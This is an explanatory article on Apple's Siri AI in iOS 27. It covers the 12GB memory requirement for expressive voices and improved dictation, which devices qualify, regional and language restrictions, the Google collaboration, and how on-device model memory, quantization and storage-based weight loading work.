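# Siri AI in iOS 27: the 12GB memory requirement and paid usage limits

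## What Siri AI is and where its requests are processed

Siri AI is the rebuilt version of Siri, the assistant on Apple's phones, tablets, computers and watches. Apple announced it on 8 June 2026 and released it on 14 September with iOS 27, the current version of the iPhone's operating system. It runs on the iPhone 15 Pro and on every model from the iPhone 16 onwards. A device's memory determines which AI models it can run by itself. The most capable of these needs 12GB, which the iPhone 17 lacks, but Siri AI itself does not need that much. Other requests go to servers, and Apple is introducing daily caps on each user's server use, starting with the iOS 27.3 update. Most plans of iCloud+, Apple's paid storage subscription, raise these caps in most countries, though not in the UK, as MacRumors reported in *Apple Says iCloud+ Plans Will Not Include Increased Siri AI Usage in UK* (2026).

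The older Siri was mostly useful for short commands such as setting a timer, calling a contact or playing a song. Siri AI can also hold a conversation and look things up in the user's own data. Apple (2026) calls the second ability personal context understanding and gives the example of finding a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message. Siri AI can also find a hotel confirmation number in an old email. It can use what is on the screen and then act in another app. For example, a user who receives a text about a potluck dinner can discuss with Siri what to bring and then add a recipe to the Notes app. For a question such as when and where to see the next solar eclipse, Siri AI searches the web and composes an answer, and the user can ask follow-up questions. A separate Siri app saves the conversations and syncs them across the user's devices.

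Apple Intelligence covers all of Apple's generative AI features, including Siri AI, the editing tools in Photos, the image generator Image Playground and automatic tab grouping in the Safari browser. Whether the memory requirement or the usage limits apply to a feature does not depend on whether it is part of Siri AI. Image Playground is not part of the assistant, but it generates images on servers, and Apple (2026) named image generation as a feature with a daily limit in its June release on Apple Intelligence. Call Context, which brings up a booking code when the user phones an airline, runs entirely on the device.

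### From the 2024 promise to iOS 27.3

Apple first promised a Siri with personal context in June 2024, when it introduced Apple Intelligence for iOS 18. It postponed the feature in 2025 and later agreed to settle a US class action over the delay. Engadget called the new assistant "long-awaited (and oft delayed)" in *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). In early testing, Engadget found that Siri AI could answer complex questions.

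Developers received a test version on the day of the June announcement, and the public release followed on 14 September. Apple had said in June that Siri AI would launch as a beta, in English first. Apple excluded iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches in the European Union, and all devices in China, from the initial release. On 26 October, it released iOS 27.2 and extended Siri AI to more languages.

Developers began testing iOS 27.3 in early November, according to AppleInsider's *First developer betas of iOS 27.3, macOS 27.3 arrive for testing* (2026). The daily limits appeared in the second beta, on 16 November. MacRumors, in *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available* (2026), reported on 1 December that Siri AI can do more in and across Apple's own apps in iOS 27.3, and that outside developers can now create actions for it to carry out. On 7 December, iOS 27.3 was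 still unreleased, but developers had the release candidate, which Apple ships if testers find no serious fault. Hardy (2026), in *Here's when Apple will launch iOS 27.3*, expected the final version within days.

### Models, memory and storage

The kind of AI model behind Siri AI is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a spoken sentence, into an output, such as a written one. To train the model, the developer feeds the program large amounts of text, images or sound, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the parameters until the outputs are good. A model with more parameters can usually do more, but it also takes up more memory.

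A phone can hold a model's parameters in memory or in storage. Memory, or RAM, is the fast working space for running apps and any model in use. Storage is slower and much larger, and it keeps photos, apps and files when the phone is off. Buyers usually see the storage figure, since Apple sells the same iPhone with different amounts of it, but that figure is a poor guide to whether the phone can run an AI model. To produce an answer, the processor has to read the model's parameters repeatedly, and storage supplies them too slowly, so a conventional model has to fit entirely in memory. A phone with 200GB of free storage can therefore still have too little memory to run a model.

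An on-device model runs on the phone, tablet or computer. The request can stay on the device, but the model shares memory and battery with everything else there. A server model runs in a data centre, on machines with far more memory. The device sends the request over the internet and receives the answer. Apple's system for this is Private Cloud Compute. Apple says it doesn't store personal data or let anyone, including Apple, see it.

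On its machine-learning research site, Apple describes the five models behind the 2026 software. AFM stands for Apple Foundation Models.

| Model | Where it runs | Parameters | Work Apple assigns to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | 3 billion | General on-device tasks |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On devices with at least 12GB of memory | 20 billion, with 1 to 4 billion active at a time | More expressive voices, more accurate dictation |
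| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple's own chips | Not disclosed | General server tasks |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple's own chips | Not disclosed | Creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google's data centres | Not disclosed | Complex reasoning, tasks in which the model operates other software |

The 12GB memory requirement applies only to AFM 3 Core Advanced, the larger on-device model. Unlike in the conventional design, the whole model stays in storage, and the device copies into memory only the parts that a given request needs.

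In tests published by Apple, its in-house graders compared the models' answers side by side. They preferred AFM 3 Cloud to Apple's 2025 server model on 64.7 percent of text prompts and the older model on 8.7 percent. When they compared AFM 3 Core with its own predecessor, the figures were 45.6 and 23.3 percent, so the server model improved by much more. They also compared AFM 3 Cloud Pro with AFM 3 Cloud, and overall satisfaction with Cloud Pro's text answers was about 10 percent higher. Apple published no comparison between an on-device model and a server model, so users can't tell from these results how much answers improve when a request leaves the phone.

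### Google's part

Apple developed these models with Google. In a joint statement on 12 January 2026, the two companies announced a multi-year collaboration under which the next Apple Foundation Models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). Gemini is Google's family of AI models. In June, Apple instead described its models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models".

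The two official phrases don't make clear how much of Gemini is inside Apple's models, and press accounts differ. 9to5Mac (2026) called Gemini the backbone of Apple's new AI efforts, while Engadget wrote only that Apple used Gemini models in training. MacStories, in *The Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced*, stressed that the server models are not Gemini models, and said that Apple trained them on proprietary data and then refined them with data from Google's models. In the most specific account, *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that all five models are distilled from Gemini models that Apple has not identified. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger one, so that it gains some of the larger model's ability without copying its parameters. That would explain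 both official phrases, since a distilled model is Apple's own but still owes much of its quality to Gemini.

Apple declined to comment on the terms of the deal when CNBC asked (Daring Fireball, 2026).

Siri AI sends a request to one of Apple's models, either on the device or in Private Cloud Compute, not to Google's chatbot. Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Nvidia processors in Google Cloud to run one of these models, AFM 3 Cloud Pro. Apple promises the same privacy there as on its own servers.

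### Three requests

Part of Siri AI's work always happens on the device. Software that Apple calls the system orchestrator connects the assistant to the Spotlight index, a searchable catalogue of the device's contents, and to the App Toolbox, which, judging by its name, is the collection of actions that apps make available. Apple says the index and the toolbox both work entirely on the device. It has said much less about where a model interprets the user's words, and the location probably varies by request.

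The request "Set a timer for ten minutes" needs no personal data or web search and hardly any reasoning. The software has to recognise the words, match them to the timer function and start the timer. That last step is an action in an app, so it should happen on the phone. Apple has not disclosed which model interprets the sentence. The news site gen-ai.news (2026), in an article on Apple's tests of the daily caps, lists setting timers, sending messages and asking quick questions among the basic requests that would remain free and unlimited. That would be expected if the phone handles them alone, but the article is a brief news summary, not a list from Apple.

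On devices with 12GB of memory, a larger on-device model transcribes dictated messages, adding punctuation, capital letters and formatting as the user speaks. The iPhone 17 also takes dictation, but without this model or the accuracy gain that Apple attributes to it. Dictation with the larger model does not need a server model, so a daily cap on server use should not affect it. Siri AI can also draft a message from a short description, imitating the tone the user normally takes with the recipient. Apple has not said which model does this, and a long draft may well need a server.

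Finally, suppose the user says, "Find the confirmation number for my hotel in Lisbon and send it to the friend I'm travelling with." Siri AI has to work out that this is two tasks, search the mail, pick the right booking, identify the friend from other messages, and then write and send the text. The search uses the Spotlight index and the sending is an app action, so both can happen on the phone. The planning is harder, and resembles the complex reasoning and operation of other software that Apple built AFM 3 Cloud Pro to handle. Two other sources also suggest that such requests go to servers. Apple's September notice, which MacRumors reproduced in *Apple's Fine Print*, listed Siri AI first among the features that rely on server-side models. According to gen-ai.news, the uses Apple intends to cap include multi-step requests that draw on personal context.

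If the planning does happen on a server, the phone has to send some of the user's data with the question, because a model cannot choose between two hotel bookings without reading them. Apple did not say in its June announcements or its technical account how much data the phone sends, what rule determines whether a request stays on the phone, or when a request goes to AFM 3 Cloud and when to the more powerful Cloud Pro. The current feature page does not help much either. Apple warns there that usage limits may apply to photo editing, Image Playground and building shortcuts, but attaches no such warning to any of the Siri AI entries, even though the September notice covers the assistant by name.

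It is also unclear whether a device with 12GB processes more of these requests locally. If it does, its owner would use up the daily allowance more slowly than the owner of an iPhone 17, and the memory requirement and the usage limit would be connected. Nothing Apple published in June supports that assumption. Its examples of what the larger on-device model adds were voices and dictation, not multi-step requests.

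## Which features need 12GB of memory, and which devices have it

In iOS 27, Siri voices with adjustable delivery and a more accurate form of dictation need 12GB of memory. In a footnote to its 8 June 2026 press release on Siri AI, Apple lists the devices that can run the larger on-device model and offer features that depend on it, "like expressive voices and more advanced dictation". The list includes the iPhone Air, the iPhone 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max, and iPads with an M4 chip or later and Macs with an M3 chip or later, provided they have at least 12GB of unified memory, which the main processor and the graphics processor share. The Vision Pro headset can also run the model if it has the M5 chip.

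The footnote names iPhone models but doesn't give their memory. MacRumors' *New iOS 27 Beta 3 Feature is Limited to These iPhone Models* (2026) reports that the voice feature needs an iPhone with 12GB, and that the iPhone 17 and all other models on sale in July had 8GB or less.

### Expressive Voices

Every device with Siri AI offers a choice of voices. On devices with the larger model, the user can also adjust the voice's pace and expressivity with two sliders in Settings. The expressivity slider changes the emphasis, according to MacRumors' *Latest iOS 27 Beta Expands Siri AI Voice Customization* (2026). The device generates the speech itself, without a server, so the feature depends on the device's hardware.

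Apple also describes the new voices as more expressive, so users should hear a difference even if they never open the settings to adjust the sliders. In Apple's own tests, the new voices had a mean opinion score, a standard five-point rating of speech quality, of 4.15, compared with 3.87 for its previous on-device voices. The gap was wider for conversational speech, at 4.24 against 3.82.

Apple introduced the feature in stages during the summer. MacRumors noted in *Siri AI Gains Customizable Voice Expressiveness and Pace* (2026) that American was the only voice option in the first test version. Apple switched on the pace and expressiveness controls in the third developer beta in July and expanded them in August. All Things How, a how-to site, found that some beta testers in Canada had a suitable device and the new Siri but no expressive voices, so a missing slider during the beta did not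 prove that a device had too little memory.

### More accurate dictation

The improved dictation works in any app where the user can speak instead of typing, so it can matter even to people who never talk to Siri. It adds punctuation and capital letters more reliably than the existing system.

Apple tested the new dictation by asking people to compare its output with the previous system's. They preferred the new text in 44.7 percent of cases and the old text in 17.6 percent, according to MacRumors' *Advanced AI Dictation Not Enabled by Default in iOS 27 Beta* (2026). They presumably had no preference in the remaining 38 percent or so. The new system also did better on six narrower measures, including layout, capturing the speaker's meaning, and handling disfluencies, such as an "um" or a sentence the speaker starts twice.

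These figures compare new software with old, so they don't show how an iPhone 17 Pro differs from an iPhone 17 when both run iOS 27. That difference may be smaller. TechRadar's phones editor wrote in *Only 3 iPhones can access the best version of Siri AI* (2026) that he expected Siri AI to improve dictation somewhat on every compatible iPhone. He presented this as his own understanding, not as an Apple announcement.

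The larger model runs entirely on the device, so dictation quality is the same without a network connection. In the first beta, the new dictation was off by default, and MacRumors did not know in June whether Apple would change that before the public release. Owners of 12GB devices who notice no improvement can check whether the option is turned on in the keyboard settings.

### Whether anything else needs 12GB

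Apple's word "like" allows for other features. Its research site uses the same word and again gives only voices and dictation as examples. MacRumors's *iPhone 17's 8GB Limit Costs It These Two Siri AI Features* (2026) and iThinkDifferent's *Siri AI on iOS 27* list the same two. MacRumors remarked that the list was shorter than the hardware requirements might suggest.

No third Apple Intelligence feature seems to need 12GB of memory. Apple's compatibility page lists about 40 features outside Siri AI, from photo editing to voicemail summaries. It shows which kinds of device offer each one and where usage limits may apply, but gives no separate memory requirement for any of them. TechRadar still expects Apple to reserve more features for the larger model in future, which the footnote would allow.

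It is doubtful that running the larger model makes phones with 12GB faster at AI tasks, although TechRadar reasons that it should. A larger model usually requires more processing, but this one uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time, so its speed could well be similar. In its announcement, Apple credits the model with better voices and dictation, not faster answers.

### The devices

Apple's compatibility page now covers the devices it has launched since June. The page separates devices that need up to 14GB of storage for Apple Intelligence from those that need up to 8GB, but it does not explicitly list which ones run the larger model. In August, the 14GB group exactly matched the devices in the June footnote. Apple has since added the iPhone Duo and changed "iPhone 17 Pro" to "iPhone 17 Pro models and later", which includes the iPhone 18 Pro and 18 Pro Max. The table treats the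 14GB group as the devices with the larger model. Its first column is based on the list of iPhones that can run iOS 27 in Apple's *iPhone User Guide*.

| Product | No Apple Intelligence | Siri AI without the 12GB features | Siri AI with the 12GB features |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | iPhone 11, 12, 13 and 14 series; iPhone SE (2nd and 3rd generation); iPhone 15 and 15 Plus | iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max; iPhone 16, 16 Plus, 16 Pro, 16 Pro Max and 16e; iPhone 17 and 17e | iPhone Air; iPhone 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max; iPhone 18 Pro and 18 Pro Max; iPhone Duo |
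| iPad | Models without an M-series chip, except the two iPad minis in the next column | iPad mini (A17 Pro); probably iPad mini (A20 Pro); models with M1, M2 or M3; models with M4 or later and less than 12GB | Models with M4 or later and at least 12GB |
| Mac | Models with Intel processors | MacBook Neo (A18 Pro); models with M1 or M2; models with M3 or later and less than 12GB | Models with M3 or later and at least 12GB |
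| Vision Pro | None | M2 model | M5 model, though perhaps without the improved dictation |
| Apple Watch | Models before Series 9 and Ultra 2; SE before SE 3 | Series 9 or later, Ultra 2 or later and SE 3, each with an Apple Intelligence iPhone | None listed |

The table applies where Siri AI is available. In the European Union and China, many of these devices do not have it.

iPads and Macs need a suitable chip as well as 12GB of memory. Apple sold some M4 iPad Pros and some M3 Macs with 8GB, so these have a suitable chip but too little memory. Older Macs can have enough memory but an unsuitable chip. A MacRumors reader complained that a MacBook Pro with an M2-generation chip and 96GB does not qualify.

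The MacBook Neo runs Siri AI but meets neither requirement, since it has 8GB of memory and an A18 Pro, a chip designed for iPhones. It was a recent product when Apple showed its list of suitable devices at the June keynote, and MacTrast's *Apple's New Siri AI is Compatible With These iPhones, iPads, and Macs* (2026) pointed out that it was not on the list.

The iPad mini with the A20 Pro chip is the least certain entry. Apple lists it among the devices that support Apple Intelligence, but not in the 14GB storage group, where the only iPads are those with an M4 chip or later. Taken literally, that puts the new iPad mini with the 8GB devices. But Apple may not have updated that line of the page, so anyone buying it for the voices or the improved dictation may want to check for them on the device.

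Sources disagree on whether the M5 Vision Pro gets the improved dictation. Apple's footnote covers the headset in a separate sentence, which lists "the model and expressive voices" but not dictation. MacRumors includes the headset among the devices that get it. Apple's wording is the better guide, because Apple would not have needed a separate sentence if the headset also got dictation.

Among iPhones, the gap is likely to narrow. In June, MacRumors reported that the standard iPhone 18, due in 2027, will have 12GB.

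### What an iPhone 17 owner gets

The iPhone 17 has 8GB of memory and still gets the new assistant with iOS 27, including conversations, search through personal data, answers from the web and the separate Siri app. The Chinese technology site IT之家 also lists on-screen awareness, Visual Intelligence and writing tools among the features the iPhone 17 keeps (*8GB内存限制，苹果iPhone 17无法使用高端Siri语音与听写功能*, 2026).

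Apple's Visual Intelligence lets the owner ask questions about what the camera or the screen shows. In the Camera app, the owner can switch to a Siri mode, point the phone at a plate of food and ask for nutritional information. In the US, the same mode can split a restaurant bill between friends through Apple's payment service. The writing tools can draft messages, revise text on request and correct mistakes as the owner types. None of these features needs the larger on-device model, and iThinkDifferent found no difference in access between an iPhone 15 Pro and an iPhone 16.

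If the sliders for pace and expressiveness are missing from the voice controls under "Apple Intelligence & Siri" in Settings, the device or region does not qualify, according to All Things How. Siri still speaks, but with the older kind of voice. The owner can pick a different voice and choose whether Siri answers aloud or only in text, according to Engadget's *How to change Siri's voice*.

The loss of improved dictation is less obvious, because the ordinary version still works. It probably makes more errors in punctuation, capital letters and wording than the improved one, and the owner has to correct them by hand. Someone who types most messages may never notice, but for someone who dictates notes all day or uses the phone hands-free, this is the more serious of the two losses.

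Apple has not offered to run either feature on its servers for phones with 8GB. An iCloud+ subscription raises the limits on server use but does not change which models the phone can run. Owners of these phones can't add memory, so they would have to buy another device to get the two features.

The same applies to the iPhone 16 Pro. eWeek's *iPhone 17 Siri AI Features Missing* argues that this phone's exclusion is disappointing in a different way, because Apple had marketed it heavily on its AI abilities. The article also mistakenly says that the qualifying iPhones have "at least 12GB of storage". The requirement is for memory, and the error could mislead buyers because every recent iPhone, including the iPhone 17, has far more than 12GB of storage.

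### When the requirement appeared, and how much it excludes

Apple published the 12GB requirement in June, two months before some of the best-known articles about it. TechSpot's *iOS 27's most advanced on-device AI needs 12GB of RAM* (2026) appeared on 9 June, the day after the announcement. TechRepublic's *iPhone 17 Siri AI Features Missing* (2026) followed on 11 August, a day after MacRumors reported on the beta with more voice options. Apple worked on the voice controls over the summer, but the list of suitable devices on its August support page was the same as in June.

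The 12GB requirement does not cover all of Siri AI, though readers can also mistakenly think it does. MacRumors' *Two iOS 27 Features Are Only Available on iPhone 17 Pro* (2026) noted on 10 June that the new Siri itself runs on the iPhone 15 Pro and newer, and TechRepublic later wrote that the iPhone 17 misses two features. Some headlines were less clear. TechRadar's said that three iPhones could access "the best version of Siri AI", which might lead someone who read only the headline to conclude that the others had a much weaker assistant, although the article itself called the uproar overblown.

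The iPhone 17 loses only two features, a much narrower exclusion than in 2024. When Apple introduced Apple Intelligence that year, the only iPhones that could run it were the 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max. The iPhone 15 and 15 Plus, then less than a year old, got none of it. Apple has again left out its current standard model, and *iPhone 17 won't get iOS 27's top-tier features, here's why* (Christoffel, 2026) treats this as a repeat of 2024.

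Until June, 8GB was the baseline for every supported device, as TechRepublic observes, so buyers could take "supports Apple Intelligence" to mean that a device had enough memory. Now a device that supports Apple Intelligence may not be able to run Apple's most capable on-device model.

### Restrictions by region and language

Access to Siri AI also depends on where a person lives. In the European Union, it is available on Macs and the Vision Pro but not on iPhones, iPads or Apple Watches. An iPhone 17 Pro owner in France therefore can't use Siri AI on the phone, even though it has the required 12GB, but can use it on a MacBook Neo with 8GB.

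Apple blames the absence of Siri AI from EU iPhones and iPads on the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that regulates large technology platforms, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says New Siri is Compatible With These iPhones, iPads, and Macs* (2026). In a June statement giving its side of the dispute, Apple (2026) said that it had no timeline for releasing Siri AI on these devices and that the European Commission had rejected all of its proposals for doing so. Other parts of Apple Intelligence do work on them, and Apple lists the photo-editing tools, Image Playground and the intelligent browsing features for EU users. It is less clear whether an iPhone 17 Pro in the EU has the improved dictation, which works outside Siri but which Apple announced as part of Siri AI.

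In mainland China, the restriction covers all of Apple Intelligence, which does not currently work on devices bought there. A device bought elsewhere loses it only if the user is in mainland China and has an Apple Account registered there, so a visitor with a foreign account can keep using it. Apple says it is still working through regulatory requirements. Once it has approval, it plans to activate a core set of features on supported devices that people already own, but it has not promised that Siri AI will be among them.

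Siri AI also requires a supported language. At its September event, Apple promised to add French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish to English in October, according to Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*. On 26 October, Apple announced that more languages were available. Apple Intelligence as a whole supports 16 languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. These include German and Italian, which were not on the October list for Siri AI. A German speaker in Switzerland, outside the EU, could therefore have most of Apple Intelligence on an iPhone 17 Pro but still have to switch to another language to use the new assistant.

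The device and Siri must also be set to the same supported language. Changing Siri's language may stop Apple Intelligence from working until the phone has downloaded the new language.

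## Why a larger on-device model needs more memory

AFM 3 Core Advanced, Apple's larger on-device model, has 20 billion parameters. Holding them all in memory would take about 5GB even after heavy compression, and the operating system and open apps already need several gigabytes. Apple loads only part of the model at a time, so the difference in memory use between it and the 3-billion-parameter AFM 3 Core is probably much smaller than the difference in parameters. Apple has not said how much more memory the larger model uses.

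A running model needs memory for more than its parameters. *An Empirical Study of On-Device Translation for Real-Time Live-Stream Chat* (2026), which measured small language models on phones, divides the total into weights, an attention cache and compute buffers. The weights are the parameters, the cache holds intermediate results for the text so far, and the buffers hold the numbers the processor is currently working on.

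### The weights

The size of the weights depends on how many there are and on their precision, which is the number of bits the device uses to store each one:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | At 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6GB | 1.5GB | 0.75GB |
| 8 billion | 16GB | 4GB | 2GB |
| 20 billion | 40GB | 10GB | 5GB |

One of these illustrations is close to a real Apple model. Apple's previous on-device model had about 3 billion parameters, most of them stored at 2 bits (Apple, 2025), which comes to roughly 0.75GB. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could run models of up to about 4 billion parameters at 4 bits by 2026. By the formula, those models take up to about 2GB.

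A model's memory use depends as much on the precision of its parameters as on their number. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 2 bits per parameter needs a third of the memory of a 3-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits.

### The attention cache

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, a step called attention relates it to the earlier ones. Repeating all the calculations for the earlier text would waste time, so the device saves two sets of numbers for every token, the keys and the values, in each of the model's layers. Their size is:

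bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per value

The 2 stands for keys and values. Layers are the successive stages of the calculation, heads are parallel units within a layer, and the head size is how many numbers each head saves. A made-up but realistic model might have 32 layers, 8 heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per value. That gives 131,072 bytes, or 128KiB, for each token. After 8,192 tokens, which is roughly 6,000 English words, the cache takes 1GiB. (A GiB is about 7 percent more than a GB.)

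The weights take the same space whatever the user asks, but the cache grows with the conversation. A request with a long email thread attached therefore needs more memory than a short question to the same model. Developers can cap the conversation's length to keep the cache small. In August 2026, the computer seller Hoxton Macs wrote that Apple's on-device model handled at most 4,096 tokens, which would halve the cache in the example to 512MiB. Hoxton Macs wrote this before macOS 27 was released, so the newer models may have a different limit.

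### A memory budget for two phones

The table uses these figures to budget memory for an 8GB phone and a 12GB phone. The first two rows are assumptions, because Apple does not publish how much memory iOS needs and apps' memory use varies widely. The small model has a compressed cache like the one Apple used in 2025, and the large model has the full cache from the example above.

| | 8GB phone, 3 billion parameters at 2 bits | 8GB phone, 8 billion parameters at 4 bits | 12GB phone, 8 billion parameters at 4 bits |
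|---|---|---|---|
| System | 3.0GB | 3.0GB | 3.0GB |
| Open apps | 2.5GB | 2.5GB | 2.5GB |
| Weights | 0.75GB | 4.0GB | 4.0GB |
| Attention cache | 0.35GB | 1.1GB | 1.1GB |
| Buffers | 0.4GB | 0.4GB | 0.4GB |
| Total | 7.0GB | 11.0GB | 11.0GB |
| Left over | 1.0GB | 3.0GB too little | 1.0GB |

If the conversation is half as long, the cache takes only about 0.5GB, and the system, the 4GB of weights, the cache and the buffers add up to 7.9GB. A phone with 8GB can then run the model, but only if it closes every open app first.

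When memory runs short, iOS closes background apps, a mechanism developers call jetsam. A closed app has to restart when the user returns to it, and may have lost a half-written form or the position in a video. The phone could instead remove the model from memory after each request, but then it would have to reload the model for the next one, which would take four seconds for 4GB of weights at 1GB a second. Neither closing apps nor reloading the model is acceptable for an assistant that people use many times a day, often while using another app. The memory budget therefore has to cover peak demand in normal use, such as dictating a message during a video call, rather than average demand.

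Outside developers who put their own models into apps have even less memory to work with, because iOS also limits the memory of each app. Apple offers a special permission that raises this limit. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026), a study of training a model on a phone, cites this permission.

### Why memory bandwidth limits speed

A model that fits in memory can still be too slow. To write one token, the processor has to read every active weight once, so the speed depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second:

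maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A phone with a memory bandwidth of 60GB a second, a round figure for illustration, can generate at most 80 tokens a second with 0.75GB of weights and 15 with 4GB. A full 1GiB cache lowers the 4GB maximum to about 12, because the processor has to read the cache for each token as well. A faster processor would not help much, since it would spend most of its time waiting for data.

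More memory does not make a model generate text faster if the bandwidth stays the same. It allows the phone to hold a larger model, which normally generates text more slowly. Bandwidth mainly limits text generation. When the model processes the user's prompt, the processor can handle many tokens in one pass over the weights, so processor speed matters more.

Storage is many times slower than memory. If a phone fetched 0.75GB of weights from storage at 1GB a second for every token, it would generate about four tokens every three seconds. So any design that keeps weights in storage has to avoid fetching most of them most of the time.

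### Lower precision and a smaller cache

The simplest way to save memory is to store each weight in fewer bits, a technique called quantization. The model also generates text faster because the processor has fewer bytes to read, but it loses some accuracy. Two bits can represent only four values, so nearly every weight has to be rounded.

To limit the damage, Apple simulated this rounding while training its 2025 model, so that training could adjust the weights to it. Apple then trained adapters, small sets of extra weights, to recover some of the lost quality. The compressed on-device model scored about 4.6 percent lower on MGSM, a test of school mathematics in several languages, and 1.5 percent higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The gain on MMLU probably comes from the extra training or from chance, since rounding adds no knowledge. Overall, the loss is small for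 weights an eighth of their size at 16 bits, although two tests are weak evidence of how often the model makes mistakes in everyday use.

Apple compressed some parts less, using 4 bits per value for the table that turns tokens into numbers and 8 bits per value for the attention cache.

Apple also shrank the cache by sharing it between layers. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple's technical report on these models, lists this as one of the main changes. Apple split the model's layers into two blocks in a ratio of 5 to 3. The layers in the second block reuse the keys and values from the last layer of the first block instead of storing their own, which cuts the cache by 37.5 percent. In the example above, 8-bit values would cut the cache from 1GiB to 512MiB, and sharing would cut it further to 320MiB.

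Sharing also shortened the wait for the first token of an answer. It presumably reduces quality somewhat, because the later layers have less specific information to work with, but Apple gave no separate figure for that. Some layers save more memory by relating each token only to recent ones, while others still cover the whole text so that the model can still use the beginning.

### Using only part of the model

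A 20-billion-parameter model still takes 5GB at 2 bits per weight, which is near the limit of compression. On the phone with 60GB a second of memory bandwidth, it would generate at most 12 tokens a second if every weight were used for each token.

A mixture-of-experts model solves the speed problem by reading only some of its weights for each token, which makes it faster than an ordinary model of the same size. Most of its weights are divided into groups called experts, and a small component called the router chooses a few experts for each token. The next token may need different experts, so a conventional mixture-of-experts model still has to keep all of them in memory and takes up as much space as the ordinary model.

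Researchers at Apple and the University of California, Santa Barbara, found a way to save both. Their method, described in *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), chooses the weights once for each prompt instead of once for each token. A small model with about 300 million parameters reads the prompt and scores the rows and columns of the main model's feed-forward layers. The device keeps those with the highest scores and ignores the rest. The weights it keeps work like an ordinary small model and write the whole answer, so the device doesn't need to load any others along the way. The researchers trained the two models together so that the main model would still work well with most of its weights missing.

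They tested the method on models with 6, 9 and 12 billion parameters, using only 3 billion for each prompt. The 9-billion-parameter version came close to the full 9-billion-parameter model. It beat an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model by 8 percentage points on coding and 5 on mathematics, even though the ordinary model had trained on nearly twice as much text. The method cut the wait for the first token by up to 57 percent and the time to write an answer by up to 41 percent, compared with running a full model. Choosing and preparing the weights added less than a tenth of a second.

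The drawback is that a single choice of weights has to suit the whole answer. For training conversations with several turns, Hou and colleagues based the choice only on the user's first message. If a conversation moves from a recipe to a tax question, weights chosen for the recipe may be a poor fit.

### Reading weights from storage

An earlier paper by Apple researchers, *LLM in a flash* (2023), dealt with using storage to run models larger than the available memory. According to *Paging the Experts* (Shams, 2026), the method reduces the amount of data the device must transfer and reads it in larger continuous blocks. It relies on sparsity, meaning that much of the model contributes nothing to a given token. PowerInfer-2, a 2024 system for smartphones, kept individual neurons in memory and overlapped reading with calculation.

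Many newer models aren't naturally sparse in this way. Hou and colleagues point out that skipping weights in them can noticeably reduce quality, so they built the selection into the training. Apple's 2026 model builds on their method and adds storage. *EStream* (2026), which cites both the 2023 paper and Apple's new model, examines how to load experts quickly on phone AI chips while the model reads a prompt.

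Storage can replace most of the memory that a large model would otherwise need. Shams, an independent researcher, ran a conventional mixture-of-experts model from storage on an iPhone 17 Pro Max. The model, a public one from the Qwen family, has about 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. It takes up about 20GB, far more than the phone's memory, but the app's measured memory use peaked at between 1.9 and 2.7GiB in his tests.

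This slowed the phone to about two to three tokens a second, which is slower than most people read. In each of four longer runs, it took about five minutes to produce 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, and the app read roughly 320GB of expert weights, more than 0.6GB per token. Some of that data may have come from the system's file cache instead of the storage chips.

One run of more than four minutes used about 1.9 percentage points of battery charge, including the screen, according to the phone's own estimate. In a separate series of shorter requests, the phone got warm enough on the twelfth to trigger the stopping rule Shams had set in advance.

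A little extra memory could make a large difference. Each token needed 320 experts, eight in each of 40 layers, totaling 540MiB. Shams replayed the recorded choices with 512MiB set aside for experts, discarding the least recently used ones first. The experts a layer had last used were always gone before the calculation returned to that layer, so no request could use a copy already in memory. With 576MiB, 39 percent of requests could. The jump also depended on the rule for discarding experts, since discarding them at random with 512MiB let 19 percent of requests use a copy already in memory. On the phone itself, runs with 576MiB took 8 to 16 percent less time in four of five valid pairs and more time in the other.

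### How Apple's larger model works

AFM 3 Core Advanced avoids most of this reading by choosing experts far less often. A small block that is always in memory uses the prompt to select a set of experts. The device copies these from flash storage into memory and combines them with shared experts, which stay active for every request, to form an ordinary small model that writes the answer. Unlike in the original method, the device updates the selection from time to time while writing, which should help when the subject changes. Each update moves relatively little data because the shared experts make up a large share of the active weights.

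If each new selection means loading 0.25GB (1 billion parameters at 2 bits each) at 1GB a second, loading takes a quarter of a second. Doing this for every token would by itself limit the device to four tokens a second, while doing it once every 32 tokens would add only about 8 milliseconds per token.

Apple also sets the number of active parameters in advance for each kind of task, from 1 to 4 billion. In Apple's tests of the expressive voices and the improved dictation, the two features that need 12GB of memory, the model ran with 1 billion active parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, the active weights would take 0.25GB in those tests and 1GB at the maximum. A 3-billion-parameter model that is always fully active would take 0.75GB, so the larger model can use less memory for its active weights, depending on the task.

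This estimate assumes 2 bits because Apple has not disclosed the precision of either 2026 model. It has said only that it compressed them substantially, using the same kind of training as in 2025. It also has not published the number of layers, the size of the attention cache or the total memory use. In June, Apple promised a technical report later that summer, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

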